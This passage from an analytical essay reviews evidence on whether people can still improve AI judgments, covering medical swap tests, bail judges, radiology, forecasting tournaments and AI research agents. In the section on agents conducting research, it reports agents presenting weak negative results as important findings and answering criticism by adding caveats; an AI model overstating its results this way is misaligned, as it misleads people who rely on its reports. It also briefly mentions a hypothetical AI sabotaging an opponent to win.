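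The doctor has better information than the formula, but she may not reason better. If someone added an entry for broken legs to the formula, she would have nothing left to contribute. She would be reasoning better if she predicted more accurately from the same facts. For example, the formula might include the facts that tonight's film is very long and that the professor teaches at eight tomorrow, but count them as two small, separate reasons not to go. She might realize that together they will keep him at home.

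Under the semi-strong reading of efficiency, which first gives the system whatever the human knows, only better reasoning counts against the system.

Meehl's example is unusually clear, because a broken leg is easy to verify and nearly settles the question. People also overrule formulas because a man looked tired or a defendant seemed sincere. Only some of these impressions predict the outcome, and people may not be able to tell which ones do.

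### Swapping doctors' decisions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether human experts add anything to an algorithm's judgment. The researchers pair cases that look the same to the algorithm, such as two patients with identical test results. For each pair, they toss a coin, and on heads they swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients. They then count the wrong decisions in the whole set, and repeat the process 1,000 times.

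If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the algorithm's inputs, swapping their decisions between the patients in a pair shouldn't matter, and the real decisions would contain about as many errors as a typical shuffle. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffles, the doctors were distinguishing between patients the algorithm could not tell apart.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine readily available facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers treated a decision to admit a patient as a forecast that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being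 sent home.

The doctors' decisions were correct 55% of the time, whereas admitting everybody with a score above 7 would have been correct 79% of the time. But that rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, while the doctors sent home about 1% of them. The doctors admitted 86% of all patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes. Doctors have good reason to accept many unnecessary admissions to avoid one death, so their lower accuracy partly reflects a goal other than maximizing correct decisions.

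The swap test avoids this problem because a swap leaves the number of admissions unchanged. The test used 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. In 44 pairs, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one of them needed admission. The doctors chose the right patient in 42 of these pairs, where a swap would have turned two correct decisions into two errors, and the wrong patient in two. In the other 956 pairs, both patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so a swap made no difference. If the doctors had been guessing, they would have had an even chance of being right in each of the 44 pairs, and a split at least this favourable would occur about once in 18 billion attempts.

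The evidence that the doctors knew something beyond the score is therefore overwhelming, but the benefit was modest. An average shuffle adds 40 errors among these 2,000 patients, so the doctors' extra knowledge improved accuracy by two percentage points. One possible source of that knowledge is asking patients about blood-thinning medicine, which makes severe bleeding more likely and isn't part of the score.

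Part of the result may arise because admission itself produces some of the outcomes it seems to predict. A patient in hospital can get urgent treatment, which counts as a bad outcome, whereas a similar patient at home is counted only if he returns or dies. Alur and colleagues reply that different specialists decide on urgent treatment and that the study tracked readmissions. This reduces the problem, but they acknowledge that their method doesn't account for decisions that affect outcomes.

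How researchers pair the cases determines what the test can show. If doctors can distinguish two patients with identical inputs, they must have information beyond those inputs. When researchers instead pair patients by the algorithm's output, the inputs may differ, so doctors who distinguish the patients may have better information or may be making better use of the same information.

Neither version would detect a constant bias, such as estimates that are always too high, so researchers have to check for that separately.

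### Finding the cases where people help

No two chest X-rays are identical, so the original swap test is of little use for images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical pairs with groups of cases that a whole class of algorithms cannot tell apart. The class might be eight particular programs, or every decision tree up to a certain size. A set of cases S qualifies if, for every algorithm f in the class,

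|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

Here X is the algorithm's input, Y is the outcome, and α is a small number. Cov is covariance, which is positive if higher predictions tend to go with higher outcomes and zero if there is no linear relationship between them. The condition therefore requires that no algorithm in the class be much use for predicting which cases within the group will have the outcome.

Alur and colleagues then check whether human judgments within each group vary with the outcome Y. If they do, the researchers fit a simple rule that converts the human's forecast Ŷ into a probability. They prove that this rule's mean squared error is lower than that of any algorithm in the class by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)², minus a small allowance that depends on α.

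Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor calls half the group ill and is right 70% of the time. If α is zero, an algorithm can do no better than predict a 50% chance of illness for every patient, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The covariance between the doctor's calls and the truth is 0.10, so the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.10² = 0.04. Predicting 70% for the patients she calls ill and 30% for the others lowers the error to 0.21. If her calls were unrelated to the truth, the rule would predict 50% for every patient.

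Alur and colleagues tried the method on a test set of 500 chest X-rays and eight leading programs for reading them. Each program and three radiologists judged whether part of a lung had collapsed, and the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Over all 500 images, the radiologists and the programs did about equally well.

On 148 of the images, all eight programs reported a collapse. The first radiologist correctly identified 84% of the collapsed lungs and cleared 43% of the others. The second scored 73% and 48%, and the third 93% and 19%. The programs gave the same answer for every image, so only the radiologists' answers helped distinguish patients with a collapsed lung from those without. An observer can pick out such images in advance from the programs' output alone.

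Handing these 148 cases to a radiologist would still not have reduced mistakes by much. The percentages imply that 106 of the lungs had collapsed and 42 had not, so the programs were right about 106. The first and third radiologists were right about 107 each, and the second about 97. The radiologists' judgments are more useful as evidence to combine with the programs' answer. A patient in this group had a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. That chance rose to 79% if the first radiologist also saw a collapse and fell to 49% if he didn't. The difference could well affect whether to order another scan.

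The radiologists and the programs saw only the image, so this can't be a broken-leg case. The radiologists got more out of the same image. But the standard of correctness was the opinion of other radiologists, who may share their blind spots, and this makes any human reader look better.

In another of the paper's experiments, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67% of the time, against 72% for an algorithm that used 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The human guesses still helped to predict success among photographs that the algorithm scored alike. The explanation is the opposite of the earlier one, since people could see the whole photograph and the algorithm had only the 33 facts.

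### Judges who overrule a risk score

Doctors' extra knowledge may help on average even if many doctors have none. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured differences between 62 judges, using 37,855 bail cases they decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020.

A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. An algorithm gives the judge a risk score and a recommendation based on the defendant's record, age and current charges, and the judge may overrule the recommendation for any reason. The judges detained 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

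A strict judge will see little misconduct because she releases few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. But nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved. The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a shift, so different judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everybody below a given risk score, and their results show roughly what would happen if the algorithm released everybody below that score. The researchers estimated the remaining difference by extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

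On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points (about 15%), with a standard error of 0.5 points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The 69% figure has a standard error of 14 points and depends on the extrapolation.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The standard error on this share is about six points, so the true figure could be close to zero, and the estimates are too noisy to identify the better judges with confidence. But luck does not explain all the differences between judges. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, a judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of her cases was 0.69 points worse in the second half. The fund managers in the earlier market studies did not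 show this persistence.

All the judges had facts that the algorithm lacked, but only a few improved on it. Good and bad judges overruled it about equally often and for defendants with similar records. They seem to have differed in how they used those facts. In a survey, the better judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on bail.

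Whether the risk score counts as efficient therefore depends on whom it is compared with. It may be efficient relative to a typical judge acting on her own, because her overrides make the results worse, but it probably isn't relative to the best judges. Even a bad judge's decisions might help a court improve on the score. If she reliably does worse than chance among defendants with the same score, the court could treat her wish to detain someone as a mild sign that he is safe to release.

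All of this treats a judge's decision as her forecast of misconduct, but judges also have careers to think about. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because a judge who follows the recommendation takes less of the blame if something goes wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to normal soon afterwards, though their knowledge of defendants presumably hadn't changed.

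The 2023 study does address some other goals judges might have. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A judge's fear of bad publicity is harder to rule out, because it doesn't appear in any court record.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues largely avoid this problem by asking for probabilities as well as decisions. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI program's predictions, or both. The average opinion of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answer.

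The program used only the image. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it ranked the patient with the condition as more likely to have it 85% of the time, outperforming 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the program's prediction with a radiologist's separate opinion raised the 85% figure to 88%. The radiologists' opinions therefore contained useful information that the program's prediction did not.

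Some of that information came from the clinical history, which brought radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' answer. A shadow on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, for example, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. The program could not take the cough into account because it did not receive the clinical history.

Yet showing radiologists the program's predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. Their own probabilities moved 18% closer to the program's, so they hadn't ignored the predictions. They became more accurate when the predicted probability of a condition was close to zero, but less accurate when it was intermediate. A radiologist who used the predictions correctly would not have become less accurate, because she could have disregarded the unhelpful ones.

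Agarwal and colleagues find that two mistakes together explain the pattern. Radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose that half of all patients have a condition, and a shadow on the image leads a radiologist to put its probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The program also reports 80%. If it is relying on the same shadow, its report adds nothing, and she should stay at 80%. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she will multiply the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. Giving it half that weight brings her to 8 to 1, or 89%, which is still too high. If the report were in fact based on independent evidence, 94% would be right and 89% too low.

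If the radiologist only underweighted the program's help, it would still move her toward the right answer, but not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice can push her past the right answer, so that she does worse than she would have alone.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best to send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the program alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the program's answer. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician-scientist Eric Topol have also called for a clear separation of roles. Rajpurkar is one of Agarwal's co-authors, so their call is not independent support.

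### Why a losing team doesn't prove efficiency

Many experiments report only how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to combine results from very different tasks.

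| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with the AI's help, but human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was the better one, adding a person usually lowered the score. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

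For example, in one experiment the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People working alone were only 55% accurate on the reviews, and the AI's help raised that to 69%. On the birds, their accuracy rose from 81% alone to 90% with the AI's help.

The bird result shows that the AI was not efficient relative to these people, because they found a way to improve on its answers. The hotel result doesn't show that the AI was efficient at judging reviews, even though people made its answers worse. They may have been able to correct some of its mistakes but, like the grandmaster with the chess engine, overruled it too often. Suppose there are 1,000 reviews and the AI is right about 730. A participant correctly overrules it on 20 reviews of hotels she knows well in her own city, and wrongly overrules it on 60 others. The team gets 690 right, or 69%. If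 she had overruled the AI only on the hotels she knew, the team would have reached 75%.

Her knowledge raises the team's score by two percentage points, and her poor judgment about when to use it lowers the score by six. The team's score shows only the net effect, so a team whose human member knew nothing useful and wrongly overruled the AI 40 times would also score 69%. Researchers need the individual answers to tell the two teams apart. They can use one set of cases to learn when the person's disagreement indicates an error by the AI, then test whether this rule improves the AI's answers on a new set.

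### Older and newer systems

Most of this evidence concerns systems far simpler than current AI.

| Study | System | What the system could see |
|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, 2023 | A bleeding score from 2000 | Nine facts about the patient |
| Alur and colleagues, 2024 | Eight X-ray programs from 2021 or earlier | The image |
| Angelova and colleagues, 2023 | A points-based score that the city introduced in 2016 | Age, record, charges and court status |
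| Agarwal and colleagues, 2026 | An X-ray program from 2019 | The image |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly AI that predicts or classifies | Varied |

We wouldn't expect a sum of nine numbers to be efficient relative to doctors. Some human advantages in these studies came from facts that a newer system could take into account. For example, a current language model can process a patient's notes and prompt for information about blood thinners, which would remove that advantage. It would still lack information that nobody enters, such as how the patient looked when he stood up.

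The best evidence on newer systems is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update automatically. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where researchers had also measured the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this gap to 0.20.

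These figures are close to the 2024 figures, even though the two analyses share almost no studies. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work, so some errors in the data are likely. They also don't separate the results by model, and they include only peer-reviewed papers. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced. The 2026 average therefore can't show whether people still add anything to the strongest current systems.

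A stronger AI will also make team scores harder to interpret, because more of people's objections to it will be wrong. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis measured how the AI performed alone. To test whether a current model is efficient relative to a group of experts, researchers would have to give it everything the experts know, record the experts' opinions before they see its answer, and then run the swap test on cases where the model gave the same answer.

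## Forecasting tournaments and AI systems in use

Forecasting tournaments are close to such a test. AI systems and expert forecasters answer questions about future events, and the organisers record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. But the organisers usually publish a ranking, and, as in the house-valuation example, the less accurate side's forecasts may still help improve the other side's.

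Suppose an AI system and a panel of experts forecast the price of petrol every month. The AI is typically wrong by 10 cents and the panel by 20 cents, and their errors are unrelated. The AI will win any long tournament, but a weighted average of 80% the AI's forecast and 20% the panel's is typically wrong by only 9 cents.

### The forecast-encompassing test

Economists look for this kind of contribution with a forecast-encompassing test. For each of many past questions, they need the AI's forecast a, the human forecast h and the outcome X. They then find the numbers c, β and γ for which

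c + βa + γh

would have predicted X with the smallest mean squared error. For a yes-or-no question, the forecasts are probabilities, and X is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

If the AI is epistemically efficient relative to these humans, they cannot improve on a, so with enough questions c will be 0, β will be 1 and γ will be 0. In the petrol example, γ is 0.2, which is evidence against efficiency. A γ of −0.2 would be too, because people could improve the AI's forecasts by moving them away from the panel's. c and β measure bias. For example, if c is 5, β is 1 and γ is 0, the AI's forecasts are 5 too low on average.

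An AI can pass this test without being efficient. Because the formula gives the human forecast the same weight on every question, the test can fail to detect that an expert predicts elections better than the AI if the expert predicts everything else worse.

Efficiency also determines how large the AI's lead should be. If nobody can improve on a, then

average of (X − h)² = average of (X − a)² + average of (a − h)².

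The last term is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, so the more an efficient AI disagrees with the humans, the larger its lead in accuracy must be. If an AI and a panel often disagree but are equally accurate, the average of their forecasts beats both, so exact parity with experts is evidence against efficiency.

Small tournaments have too few questions to settle whether an AI is epistemically efficient relative to humans. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of probabilities. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an AI and a human panel both score about 0.1 and their forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, 100 questions give a margin of error of about ±0.6 on γ, the human weight. That is too wide to distinguish a weight of zero from a weight of 0.5. Detecting a weight of 0.2 would take nearly 1,000 questions.

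### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past tournaments. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar websites, where people bet on events or forecast them. The institute's earlier report *How well can large language models predict the future?* lists Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

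The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions.

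Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to account for the difference in timing, but the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

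The 2024 exercise was small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters took part and that 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions now have known outcomes. Cassi's entry dates from May 2026, so it and the superforecasters never answered the same questions, and nobody can run an encompassing test on the two.

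Dominus compares Cassi and the superforecasters with the market price on the day forecasts were due. On market questions, Cassi's mean squared error was 0.022 lower than the price's (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower (0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is about 0.005. If their forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, an efficient AI should lead by 0.010, and an AI that deserved only half the weight in a combined forecast should have no lead. The intervals are too wide to tell which case fits Cassi.

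Of the 527 forecasters with enough market questions to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters are the most likely exceptions, because others had singled them out before Dominus's analysis.

Some of the AI systems' accuracy also comes from people. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and its staff run their own AI models with and without that price. On the benchmark's 100-point index, always answering 50% scores 50. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made the price less accurate.

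An AI that copied a well-informed market would pass an encompassing test against that market, because the market price would add no information to the AI's forecasts. The forecasts would still depend on the traders, and would get worse if they stopped trading.

### Metaculus tournaments

On the forecasting website Metaculus, AI systems and experts answer the same questions. Metaculus selects ten professional forecasters, or Pros, by their record and compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best AI bots. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, so that they aren't chosen for lucky answers on the shared ones. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The Pros have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another.

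The bots' score on a question is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and q is the probability the Pros gave it. A score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving about 57% to outcomes that the Pros gave 70%, and a score of −1.25 corresponds to the bots giving them about 69%.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
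| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is derived from that p-value. The spring comparison covered 99 questions. The improvement since 2025 is large, but the change between spring and summer could easily be due to chance.

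An efficient bot team should score above zero. If the bots forecast 50%, the Pros forecast 60% and the correct probability is 50%, the bots' expected score is 100 × (0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4)), or about 2. If the bots' forecast and the correct probability are both 40% instead, it is about 8. The spring result is therefore just compatible with an efficient bot team if the two teams' forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points or less, but not if they typically differed by twenty.

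The spring results suggest that the teams had different strengths. In its fuller account, Metaculus reports that the Pros were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but that when the bots won, their margins were often larger. The bots' average score was 3.5 on numeric questions and −2.5 on yes-or-no questions. Using the bots for numeric questions and the Pros for the rest might do better than either team alone, although Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

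A team that pooled Pros and bots would give better evidence of whether each adds to the other, if the organisers chose the weights carefully. Adding weaker forecasters with equal weight can make a combination worse, even when their forecasts contain useful information. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten.

The seasonal Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to both people and AI systems. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who estimates he spent less than 150 hours on his bot, beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

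The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the Hindustan Times report gives finishing places but no scores or margins of error. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such wins as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head competition. Leading forecasters also use AI for research, so their forecasts are no longer purely human. If those forecasts kept some weight when combined with one AI system's, part of that weight might be due to another AI system.

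### AI forecasts and market prices together

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, is the closest thing to a large encompassing test. It describes a system in which several AI agents search the news independently and make forecasts. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements between them, searches again to resolve these, and produces a single probability.

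They tested it on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone, so neither forecast made the other redundant. If the weights on two forecasts must add up to 100%, the best mixture gives more than half to the more accurate one, however closely their errors are related. The best mixture here therefore gives the price more than half the weight, but it would give the price none if the system were efficient.

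Because the 1,610 events had already happened, the system might have found the answers while searching. Alur and colleagues built a method to detect such leaks and also tested the system on markets that were still open, where it was competitive with the market price in what they call a modest sample. The system is a year old, and the gap between bots and Pros on Metaculus has nearly closed since then.

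More recent evidence comes from trading. The company FutureSearch bets on questions where its AI's forecast differs from the price on Kalshi, a prediction market, and made 6% on $100,000 in about three months, according to Hindustan Times. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a claim by FutureSearch that it beat the stock market by 25%, and says this could be luck. These examples may also be unrepresentative, since traders who lost money have less reason to report their results.

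Even if these profits come from skill, they show only that the AI can improve on the price. An efficient AI would also have nothing to learn from the price, and its owner could ignore the price except when calculating how much to bet. As more AI systems trade, prices will reflect more AI forecasts, so an AI that gained from looking at the price might be learning from other AI systems.

### Errors with a known direction

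The encompassing test can also reveal bias in an AI's forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that language models gave probabilities too close to 50%. A model might give 60% when the right probability was 85%. Anyone who knew of this bias could predict that a forecast of 60% was too low and one of 40% too high, so the models weren't epistemically efficient relative to those people.

A simple formula reduces the error by making forecasts more extreme. For example, squaring the odds turns 75%, or 3 to 1, into 90%, or 9 to 1. It turns 25% into 10% and leaves 50% unchanged. Alur and colleagues apply a similar correction as the last step of their system, so the finished forecasts need not have the language model's bias. Newer systems may not be biased in the same direction, since Telling the Future describes AI forecasters that are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

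Forecasts about AI itself may contain a more persistent error. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. The article lists as one of their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, which gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous problems in mathematics) that year.

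This error might count against the AI systems relative to people who expected faster progress all along and said which forecasts were too low, but it would not count against them relative to superforecasters who share it. However, the people who expected faster progress have fewer independent successes than it seems, because the questions are closely related. If AI improves faster than forecasters expect, their forecasts about mathematics, programming and company revenues will all be wrong in the same direction. Some experts therefore treat all the underestimates since 2022 as one large error, which might not recur.

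### From forecasts to decisions

Choosing a strategy usually requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if somebody takes a particular action, such as how a government's vaccine requirement would affect deaths. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* was published, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

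The institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on, as they can in chess, but Freeciv involves more kinds of decisions.

An AI with good forecasts can still act on them badly. The company Stair AI (2026) had 56 AI agents bet on World Cup football matches and recorded their stated probabilities. Over 103 matches, 68% of the agents would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets to match those probabilities. If the result holds up, these agents weren't instrumentally efficient relative to anyone who could suggest sizing bets that way.

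Stair AI sells tools for auditing agents, so it benefits from finding such faults. The evidence is also weaker than 56 agents might suggest, because they all bet on the same matches and a few surprising results could have made the rule look good for most of them. Stair AI also reports that agents bet against the outcome their own reasoning favoured 24% of the time, but this isn't necessarily a mistake. If a team has a 60% chance of winning and the market prices it at 70%, the better bet is against it.

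### Agents doing engineering and research

AI systems now also carry out long tasks. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. An intervention shows that an agent was not instrumentally efficient if the person replaced its bad plan with a better one, but not if they only supplied a missing password. The figure also excludes failed tasks, including any that a person could have rescued.

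Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the agents' choices more closely in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They asked AI agents to answer the central questions of two papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The agents used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further computing for experiments. Their goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

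The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated. They then presented the weak negative results as important findings.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also had months of experience with the question, so some of their objections may reflect information that the agents lacked. But several of the agents' mistakes can be recognized without sharing the reviewers' taste or private information. Both agents left more than half of the model budget unspent, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it. They dropped their most ambitious aims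 within ten hours, made no fundamental change of direction after that, and ignored the limit on the paper's length. Someone who knew only the goal and the rules could have suggested a better plan, such as spending the remaining money on a larger experiment.

The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper. The AI system as a whole could recognise that its work was inadequate but failed to choose a better strategy.

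Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's software for it. They saw nearly all the same faults, so a poor match between one model and its software probably doesn't explain the result. Two papers are still a small sample, and the team plans to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Results were more favourable in an Anthropic study from August 2026, where the best methods from automated researchers outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers on the seven failures examined. Comparing only the best automated methods gives the machines an advantage if they had more attempts than the people, and an untested idea is easier to beat than one its author has had time to develop. Even under equal conditions, the result wouldn't show whether people could improve the winning methods.

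### Chosen tasks and untried plans

People choose the tasks in all these records, and they tend to pick ones they can score soon. The Metaculus Cup, for example, runs for about four months. When Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, the system gave a 7% chance, and nobody can score that answer for years. In most research tests, an agent tries to improve a number that a program can check, so the tests don't measure whether it can choose a question worth asking. Managers may also give agents only work that the agents already do well, so a low rate of human correction could reflect the managers' caution.

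Developers also influence which results become public. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a company can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. They also note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model, saying it had saved researchers several weeks, but did not mention this help in the model's 81-page safety and capability report. Outside researchers can't tell from an announcement of time saved how often people had to correct the model.

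An agent's finished work also doesn't show what would have happened under a different plan. Kirgis and colleagues partly avoid this problem because the original authors had already pursued the same questions in their own way. Most companies have no such comparison. A company could create one by asking several experts to propose changes before the agent starts, then tossing a coin to decide whether to adopt them. After many tasks, it could compare the results with and without the changes. This would work for routine programming, but not for one-off decisions such as a merger.

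## Is the definition sharper or more testable than "greatly exceeds"?

Most tests of AI systems measure how far a system is ahead of people, which is what Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" refers to. Few check whether people could still improve the system's answers, which determines whether it is efficient. A system can do well by one standard and badly by the other, and a tester has to specify different missing details before applying each one.

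### Margin, breadth and comparison group

Efficiency has the more definite threshold, because human added value is either zero or it isn't. With "greatly exceeds", somebody has to decide how large a lead counts as "greatly".

A vague word can still be useful. The software developer Maciej Cegłowski accused writers on AI risk of relying on woolly definitions. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that the best arguments do depend on some vague terms, but that this is different from using one term in two senses. Vagueness causes trouble mainly in borderline cases. A machine that did a century's worth of physics in a week would clearly "greatly exceed" physicists, even without a numerical threshold.

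The size of a lead also matters in itself. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a strongly superhuman AI might win despite a large initial disadvantage, for example by starting with $1,000 and conquering the stock market within a month. Efficiency alone gives no reason to expect this, since an efficient system might be only slightly better than the best traders and turn $1,000 into only slightly more than they would.

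No machine can greatly exceed people at tasks they already do perfectly, such as reading a clock or copying out a phone number. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows for some exceptions like these, but if the list of domains contains enough of them, no machine can meet his definition. The efficiency definition doesn't need an exception, because people can't improve on a machine that also does these tasks perfectly.

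Both wordings depend on where one domain ends and the next begins. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, points out that a superintelligence can't beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe as a logical puzzle. But if it badly wanted to win a real game, it might sabotage its opponent, which would give it plenty of room to outperform a human.

Bostrom's definition is also relative to people, although he doesn't specify which people or what help they have. This matters when judging whether a company is superintelligent. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* explains that a company can do work far beyond any one person, such as designing every part of a smartphone, if its employees can divide the work into pieces one person can handle. Of Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence, companies come closest to "collective", but he reserves that term for systems much more powerful than today's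 human groups.

Another of his kinds is "speed superintelligence", a mind that works much faster than ours. Suppose such a mind reasons no better than a skilled engineer but a thousand times faster. It could design a bridge in an afternoon that would take her months, so it greatly exceeds her at any task with a deadline. But it would also make a skilled engineer's mistakes, and a team with a year to check the design would probably find some. At most, it is efficient relative to people who have to answer just as quickly.

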